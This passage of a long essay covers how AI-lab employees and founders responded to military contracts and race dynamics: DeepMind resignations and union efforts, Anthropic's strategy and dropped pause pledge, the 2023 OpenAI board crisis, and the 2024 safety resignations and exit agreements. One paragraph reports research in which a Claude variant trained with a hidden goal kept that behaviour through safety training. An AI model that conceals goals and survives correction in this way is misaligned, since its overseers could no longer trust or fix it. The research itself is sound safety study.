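The restrictions are also hard to enforce. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and could see little of it. "Appropriate" oversight might mean little in practice. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that people can't properly check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. An operator with an hour to check 300 targets would have 12 seconds for each.

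The Pentagon found imperfect replacements for Anthropic within months. Lovely wrote in May that the government depended on Anthropic more than ever because of the hacking capabilities of the company's unreleased Mythos model, and that both sides were reportedly seeking a settlement. The Pentagon also gave itself more than six months to stop using Claude.

The argument that somebody less careful would take over is weak here, because the Pentagon would keep Anthropic only if Anthropic dropped the two limits. If Anthropic had signed, it would have supplied the same uses as its rivals and given the Pentagon one more good model for them. It might still have had some influence from inside, for example by training Claude to be cautious. But the Pentagon treated Claude's refusals as a reason to exclude it, so that influence might not have lasted.

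Several DeepMind employees resigned over Google's Pentagon deal. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, left in June and wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Liguori, an engineer, left in October after three years. Biddle (2026) emphasises in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to existing military contracts rather than a hypothetical AI apocalypse.

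The Pentagon lost nothing it needed when Liguori left, because she had been using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She now calls that work "building the nice face of the devil", because she thinks such projects make the company look better than it is. Her resignation had more effect because she released DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. In Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Liguori says she found no such restrictive clause at any other frontier developer. Google now plans to amend the contracts retroactively, which may make it easier for employees who resign to explain why.

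Fear may help explain why only about 600 people signed the April 2026 letter, compared with about 4,000 who signed the Maven letter. Liguori told the BBC that staff were scared of retaliation. Google says it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. The 2026 letter also asked for more than many employees wanted. Liguori says the two red lines have broad support inside DeepMind, but that military work as such is "a much more debated topic".

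### The case for military work

Liguori told Biddle that many of her colleagues accept that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Hassabis made a similar argument when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Scientists gave a similar reason for building the atomic bomb, but they overestimated Germany's progress. Russia and China, however, clearly have powerful armed forces, and an engineer who thinks democracies should have armies has to accept that somebody will equip them. If capable engineers refuse, soldiers may get software that makes more mistakes and kills more civilians.

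This is a good argument for doing some military work, and Anthropic acted on it. It is a weaker argument for the two uses that Anthropic refused. Mass surveillance of Americans would do little to deter a foreign army. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because a country that waits for human decisions could lose to one that doesn't. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". But a fast weapon could still hit the wrong people if it hasn't been tested enough, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the Pentagon is deploying AI too quickly to test it rigorously.

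The Pentagon's argument about authority applies to both uses. Voters can't remove a software company's managers the way they can remove a government. If the law permits an operation, it seems wrong for a supplier to decide whether it goes ahead, and dangerous for a commander to find out halfway through that the software can't be used for it. Even someone who shares Anthropic's views on surveillance might not want another company to impose its own views on the military.

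One reply is that a company that declines to sell something does not overrule the government, which can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Another is that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible, as in Amodei's example of commercial data. Congress could close that gap with a law that binds every supplier, regardless of any company's conscience. Until it does, contracts are one of the few ways to limit how the government uses AI.

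People with national security experience disagree about whether Anthropic's position or the Pentagon's makes America safer. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with President Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

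### The union at Google DeepMind

Letters had failed to stop the Pentagon deal, so some of DeepMind's London staff turned to a union. In May 2026, 98% of voting members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind backed a request for Google to recognise it jointly with another union, Unite. Only CWU members voted, so the result does not measure support among the office's 1,000 or more employees.

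Google workers seeking union recognition wanted the company to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

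Google turned down the request on May 20 but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service. British rules allowed 20 working days for negotiation, which both sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. By December 1 the staff had not voted in a formal ballot, which would cover about 1,200 employees. Supporters told Steinhorn they hoped more than half would take part.

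Winning the ballot would not give the staff control over Google's contracts. The CWU's formal request covered bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy falls outside it, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Google now argues that employees can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on.

A right to refuse individual projects might be easier to win. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains that British employers and unions may make agreements about the "allocation of work or duties". Such an agreement could arguably include a right to refuse projects, but Google would have to consent, because compulsory recognition covers only a limited set of subjects. Courts usually can't enforce these agreements, so if Google broke one, the union's last resort would be a strike or other industrial action.

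The right to refuse would do little to stop military work if only a few people used it. Google could give the task to somebody else, or the Pentagon could use a general-purpose model that was not built for war. The engineers at East Kilbride knew which engines belonged to Chile, but an engineer who improves Gemini improves it for every customer at once. To withhold her work from the Pentagon, she would have to withhold it from hospitals and schools too. Refusing would therefore do more harm to people who depend on the product, but it would also give Google more to lose. Staff at DeepMind are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that keeping them is a major worry for its managers. Liguori now thinks petitions were not enough, and said after she resigned, "We should have gone on strike this year."

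## Leaving to found a more careful rival

An engineer who objects to how a company builds AI can also leave and build it herself, if enough colleagues join her and enough investors fund her. The founders of Anthropic did this when they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Their departure added a competitor, whereas most refusals only take labour away from a project.

OpenAI and xAI were also started by people who worried about who would build advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public after Musk sued OpenAI. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Musk later fell out with Altman and started xAI in 2023.

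### The founders' argument

Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and his Anthropic co-founders said they left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start, according to a 2023 Vox article. OpenAI replaced them well enough to release ChatGPT less than two years after they left.

Leaving OpenAI also made Anthropic's founders extremely rich. Investors valued the company at $4.1 billion in 2023, a tiny fraction of what it may be worth when it lists on the stock market. Rotblat, by contrast, lost his research notes, and Hunter lost her job. The founders' exit is therefore weaker evidence that they objected strongly, although they could hardly have counted on such a fortune in 2020.

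Anthropic's founders argued first that nobody could do good safety research without frontier models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox that the research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Only well-funded companies could build such models, so Anthropic had to become one.

Evan Hubinger was planning an experiment of this kind when Vox visited. His team wanted to build a version of Claude with a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training removed it. In January 2024 the team reported that safety training had failed to remove similar hidden behaviour. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models, so researchers who had only small models might have underestimated the problem.

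Vox noted that it was quite self-serving for a company to conclude that safety required it to raise billions of dollars. The argument also shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, which they could have without owning the company that builds them. In 2021 outsiders had little hope of getting that access. By late 2026 Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who had much the same access as its employees, so this reason for founding a company is weaker now.

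Amodei also hoped to change how other companies behaved, through what he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Rivals could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published. Responsible practices would attract talented people, so rivals would have to match those practices to hire them. Detailed public analysis of the risks would help society oversee the whole industry. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

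Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired chose it because of a particular responsible practice. When one of them accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* reports that he had already described the method in a November 2024 interview, where he said that after the fifth such message the other company "gets really sick of it".

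One company could plausibly influence another this way, because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei's account doesn't say what X was in any of these cases, so outsiders can't check whether a rival changed what it did or only asked about it.

### What a lead is worth

A careful company at the front of the race could reduce the danger by winning or by making its rivals more careful. But it may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work.

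Suppose a careful company and its rival each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence first. Disaster is 10% likely if the careful company wins and 20% likely if the rival does. The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%. If the careful company raises its chance of winning to 51%, the total risk falls to 14.9%. But if its efforts to get ahead also speed up the race and add more than 0.1 percentage points to each company's risk, the total risk rises above 15%.

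| What changes | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| The careful company's chance of winning rises to 51% | 14.9% |
| The careful company's chance of winning rises to 70% | 13% |
| The rival copies some safeguards, which cut its own risk to 18% | 14% |
| A faster race adds half a point to each company's risk | 15.5% |

The gain from getting ahead is the rise in the company's chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the two risks. If the real gap were only 2 points, the gain from that extra 1% chance of winning would be 0.02 points. Nobody has measured the gap, and a company that believes it is careful is likely to overestimate it.

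Influence over the rival can be worth much more. Persuading it to cut its risk from 20% to 18% does as much good as raising the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. This supports Amodei's claim that the race to the top is about more than winning, but it also raises the question of whether Anthropic has to be in front.

Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others for the better, though less strongly, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose a careful company would pose a 10% risk if it won. If it stays behind, it has a 30% chance of winning and persuades its rival to cut its risk to 18%, so the total risk is 15.6%. If it keeps pace, it has a 50% chance of winning and its greater influence gets the rival's risk down to 17%, so the total is 13.5%. Keeping pace is then the better choice unless it speeds up the race enough to add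 more than 2.1 percentage points of risk.

Anthropic's founders could have been right to start the company even if some of its later efforts to get ahead did more harm than good, because the case for each is different. If every existing developer carried a 20% risk, a newcomer with a 10% risk and a one in three chance of winning would cut the total to 16.7%. It would do good overall unless its arrival added more than 3.3 percentage points of risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a third team can add far more than that, but that team is no more careful than the others.

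### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment gave outsiders a way to tell a careful company from its rivals, since the careful company would stop where the others might carry on.

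The promise always had a loophole. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. But some people who had discussed the policy with Anthropic's staff came away believing the commitment was firm.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI says Anthropic justified this mainly as a collective-action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down while the others didn't. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). An engineer makes the same argument when she says that her refusal would change nothing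 because the company would carry on.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, and provides for outside reviewers. Anthropic also committed to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts. It would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", wording that Axios quoted in a report excerpted in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

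A company with this policy will stop when it is comfortably ahead, which is when it loses least by stopping. It makes no promise to stop in a close race, and in Stafford's model, leaders take the most risks when the race is close and the rival is hostile. Any difference between Anthropic and its rivals in that situation has to come from better safeguards, since Anthropic no longer promises to be more willing to stop.

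The change is still defensible. Pausing alone could have made disaster more likely if a careless rival then won. With the numbers above, a pause that cut Anthropic's chance of winning from 50% to 20% would add 3 percentage points to the total risk, unless it also slowed the rival or made the rival more careful. This reasoning depends heavily on rivals being much more careless than Anthropic, which Anthropic judges for itself.

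The founders had tried to protect the company from commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. A trust whose members own no shares would eventually elect three of the company's five directors. Vox described the trust as a kind of "kill switch". Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, so neither body prevented this one. They may have found the reasons convincing.

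Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, also left in February 2026. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Coxon, who resigned seven months later, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for some principles, since it was fighting the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons at the time.

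### What rivals copied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best-known example of a practice that spread. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both linked safeguards to levels of capability, like Anthropic's. But METR had been promoting the idea too, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google would probably have published some kind of policy anyway, though Anthropic gave them a model to copy and may have made it embarrassing to have no policy.

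The evidence is better for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with employee-like access, because a rival said openly that it was following Anthropic's example. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of them.

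Even some harsh critics accept that Anthropic has had this sort of influence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Companies can copy weaker practices too. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic had written a similar clause six months earlier, though nobody has shown that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic. But if a leading company's promises put pressure on its rivals, they have less reason to keep their own promises once the leader gives one up.

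Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that even successful copying would be enough. He likes the recruitment method but worries that candidates might praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. His main objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and drawing other companies into both. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the second race achieves too little to justify the first. He sees even less reason to run the first race so hard because Amodei admits that a company can influence others from second place.

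Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they build carefully, test thoroughly and hold models back when something looks wrong. If he is right, rivals reduce the danger a great deal by copying good practices. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, a company that copies the best available practices is still likely to fail, and the time lost to a faster race matters more.

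### Whether Anthropic sped up its rivals

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to a 2023 report in The Atlantic, rumours reached OpenAI that autumn that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders told their staff to launch one within weeks. That chatbot was ChatGPT, and its release alarmed Google. OpenAI already had the technology and might have released it soon anyway. But if the report is right, Anthropic hastened a rival's release even though it had held back its own model, because OpenAI was reacting to what it expected Anthropic to do.

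By 2026 Anthropic was often in the lead. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, listed nine of the company's recent actions that he thought conflicted with its mission. They included a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the new scaling policy.

Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled some of these things better, including that comment. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and said the spending was ordinary business that predated his call for slowing down. But a frontier developer's ordinary business speeds up the race, so his reply explains the spending without answering the worry about speed.

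He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money:

- It had its first models of the Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. Until then it offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Amodei thinks this used up a significant part of a lead of several months.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block harmless questions from biologists, and competitors use this to win customers.
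- It supported SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.
- It refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.

The Mythos delay is the best evidence for Amodei's strategy, because a company that was behind would have had no lead to give up. The delay also gave other companies time to repair their systems before many people had AI that could attack them. Mowshowitz thinks some of the choices Amodei lists were less voluntary than they look, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

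A lead over competitors helps safety only if it gives a developer enough time for safety research. CA23 believes that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research before going further. He expects that lead to be less than a month by then. A month of safety work would probably not justify years of speeding up the race.

Anthropic may also have made building AI more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira argued that if a company so worried about the dangers is building AI anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. The effect Shapira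 describes would be hard to detect, and OpenAI and Google had been building AI for years before they could point to Anthropic as a justification.

Nobody has shown whether Anthropic caused a rival's model to arrive sooner, or by how many months. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, so the remaining dispute is over how much. If a company raises its chance of winning by only a percentage point or two, even a small speedup could outweigh the benefit.

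### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

On December 1, 2026, former Anthropic employee Shaya Zarkesh published an argument that the belief in staying ahead had itself become dangerous. He had joined the company in October 2024 to train Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before he wrote the piece, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

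Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He thinks the trouble starts with that sincerity, because people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. He was increasingly disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make any decision that risked falling behind.

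He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also describes two safety policies that he says Anthropic gave up because of competition. One was the promise to pause. The other was a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which a developer keeps no record of what a customer does with its models.

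Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, including delaying the training of its next frontier model. But he still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also thinks it helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

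Zarkesh is more worried about distrust. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so the better it thinks of its competitors, the weaker its own case becomes. He argues that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman. Individuals feel the same pressure, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. He recognised how far this had affected his own reasoning only after he left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company.

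Distrust matters because developers need some trust in each other to agree to slow down together. Zarkesh writes that even with outside evaluators, there will be ambiguous cases in which each company has to believe that the others are keeping to the spirit of the deal. In the two-company example, suppose that an agreement to slow down would halve both companies' risks, cutting the overall risk from 15% to 7.5%. If hostility makes such an agreement just 2 percentage points less likely, it adds 0.15 points to the expected risk. That is more than the risk removed by raising the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 51%.

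His example is OpenAI's decision to publish the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the rate at which it falls shows how fast a company's models are improving before later training. Frontier developers guard these figures closely, and OpenAI published them without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch". He acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity out of self-interest, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a finished model is. But every possible measure has flaws, and he fears that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection to any rule that would make it lose its position, without being able to tell whether competition is its real motive.

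Amodei's essay on slowing down had appeared the day before the letter. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh thought the essay's brief reference to OpenAI's disclosure was dismissive. He added that a company can hardly set an example for rivals it has antagonized. This objection applies to the parts of the race to the top that require some goodwill, such as a rival's decision to share secrets or accept a limit on its own progress. It applies less to recruitment, since a rival that loses recruits to Anthropic has a reason to copy its practices even if it resents the company.

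Zarkesh now thinks he was "far too cynical" about Altman. But he also said that there were historical reasons for Anthropic's distrust, and that he had been frightened by how lightly OpenAI seemed to take some risks, according to *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* on the Chinese news site IT之家. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and his former colleagues to meet more people outside the company.

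The letter is good evidence of how the argument for staying ahead felt to someone who had accepted it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has made the world less safe, because Zarkesh does not estimate how much the company sped up the race or how likely an agreement would have been without it. Motivated reasoning can also affect people who leave, since they have a motive to believe they were right to go. OpenAI could also be sincere about slowing down and still be less careful than Anthropic.

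In June 2026, Anthropic was still arguing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us*. Olson asks why an explosion of AI capabilities would be any safer if it began at Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei answers that developers can make AI safe by building it carefully, and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he now wants the industry to slow down.

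His proposal gives Anthropic a chance to answer Zarkesh. If a company wants to lead only because its lead makes everyone safer, it should accept a limit that would end its lead, as long as the limit also binds its rivals and reduces the risk by more than its lead does.

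## Staff power at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a small group, and the company carried on without them. In November 2023, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave together after the board fired Sam Altman, and within two days the board agreed to take him back. Over the following year, several safety researchers resigned because they had lost faith in the company. They won OpenAI's staff more freedom to speak, but nobody has shown that they slowed the company down.

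### The revolt against the board

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could fire the chief executive without asking investors or staff. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company. DatacenterDynamics named the four directors as Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

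Altman spent the weekend negotiating to return. The talks failed, and the board gave his job to Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, according to Tech Monitor (2023). On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

The same day, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the day's final total at 747 out of 770, or 97%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever also signed, and said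 publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The staff had demanded that the whole board resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Mobile World Live reports that they had also asked for two new directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, and only Taylor joined. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct. In March 2024 the lawyers who ran the inquiry concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

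### Why the threat worked

The directors had a legal right to refuse, but they could not have hired 747 replacements who knew how to build OpenAI's models. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their pay. They therefore risked very little income, unlike most people who threaten to resign.

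OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, as well as any loyalty they felt. Before his dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees lost nothing by signing the letter, and doing so might rescue the sale, which went ahead after Altman returned.

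Leaving for Microsoft would have been a harder choice, and it depended on what colleagues did. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $1 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if it collapses, and she would give up $200,000 to keep working with Altman and her team. She should stay if she thinks OpenAI has more than a 20% chance of surviving. If 30 colleagues have signed the letter threatening to leave, she has a lot to lose by going, but if 700 have, her shares are probably worthless wherever she works. Each new signature therefore made it easier for the next person to sign with a real intention of leaving.

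Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Microsoft and other investors also pressed the board to bring him back. But the letter probably made a large difference, because the talks had failed before it and succeeded the day after.

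### Why this power favoured continuing

The signatories complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". OpenAI's charter put the benefit of humanity ahead of the company's interests, so a director who had come to think OpenAI dangerous could reasonably have preferred to close it, though this would be a strange view for most boards to hold.

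Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed most of the reason for the directors to close the company. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers, so with the staff it could have resumed the work after some delay. A frontier developer is normally much harder to replace than one of its engineers, but here a richer company was offering to replace almost all of OpenAI at once.

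The staff's threat was powerful because OpenAI would have lost nearly all its workers, while AI developers as a group would have lost hardly any. Employees who wanted AI to advance more slowly could not have made an equivalent threat, because no competitor would have hired 700 people to slow down development. They could have threatened to stop work altogether, but they would have given up their salaries, and their shares would have lost value if they succeeded. They could also have threatened to move to a more careful developer. That might have won better safeguards at OpenAI, but carrying out the threat would have strengthened another competitor.

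Employees were choosing between Altman, whom they knew, and a board that would not give detailed reasons that week for removing him, so their choice does not show that 97% of them preferred speed to safety. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

### The resignations of 2024

The people who left over the following year did not leave together, and they gave different reasons.

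| Who left | When | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Thought OpenAI was putting new products ahead of safety | Testified to a Senate subcommittee |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly | Wrote forecasts of AI's development |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Wanted to pursue a project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence |
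| Jan Leike | May | Disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October | Wanted to publish freely and be independent of the industry | Worked on AI policy outside the companies |

Leike was the bluntest of the senior people. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* also quotes this criticism. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. His statement doesn't support the idea that he left over safety, which many people assumed because he had voted to remove Altman six months earlier. Schulman said that OpenAI's leaders had supported his alignment work.

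Half the people in the table went to other companies that were trying to build advanced AI, so the industry kept their labour even though OpenAI lost it. Even someone who fears AI might think Leike's and Schulman's moves were good, because they could do safety research at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

Sutskever and Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than they are. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members and their work to other groups.

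Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and had found it harder and harder to do its research. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk. Leike's team was to get a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023, over four years in which the company planned to grow enormously. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also gave outsiders no way to check how much the team was using, so the public learned about the shortfall only because people complained.

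### The exit agreements

Most people who left OpenAI would have risked a lot of money by complaining as Leike did. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made this promise. If they refused, they could lose their vested shares (strictly, rights to part of its future profits). Employers often offer severance pay in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

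Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. He said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He mentioned his refusal on the forum LessWrong, and in May 2024 Vox published the agreement's terms.

Altman responded that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision, that he had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not hold them to their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

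Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement had a clearer effect than his departure. OpenAI could hire another researcher, but anyone who signed had promised to keep the agreement secret, so only someone who refused could safely disclose it. Others could have done the same, though few would give up most of their savings to do it. Kokotajlo remained free to say why he had left, unlike Rotblat, who had agreed to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Within weeks of the publicity, OpenAI changed its rules for everyone else.

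The change did not reach Google DeepMind, whose lifetime ban on criticism Sofia Liguori exposed in 2026.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for similar protection across the industry. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued that the companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than governments or the public do, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks are not illegal.

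They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let employees raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

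The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee who publishes evidence that a model can help make a weapon might also help somebody make one, and she would be judging for herself whether the other channels had failed. Hilton and colleagues conceded part of this, accepting that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, if one existed, and should never release more than necessary.

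OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The Decoder noted that the company already had an anonymous hotline and had just formed a safety committee. But Altman sat on that committee until September 2024, so before then an employee worried about his priorities would have been appealing partly to him.

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all withheld their names. Seven months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI employees had openly told the board to resign. Unlike the four who signed the letter, they had the support of the company's best-known leader and another job waiting.

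### Protection in law

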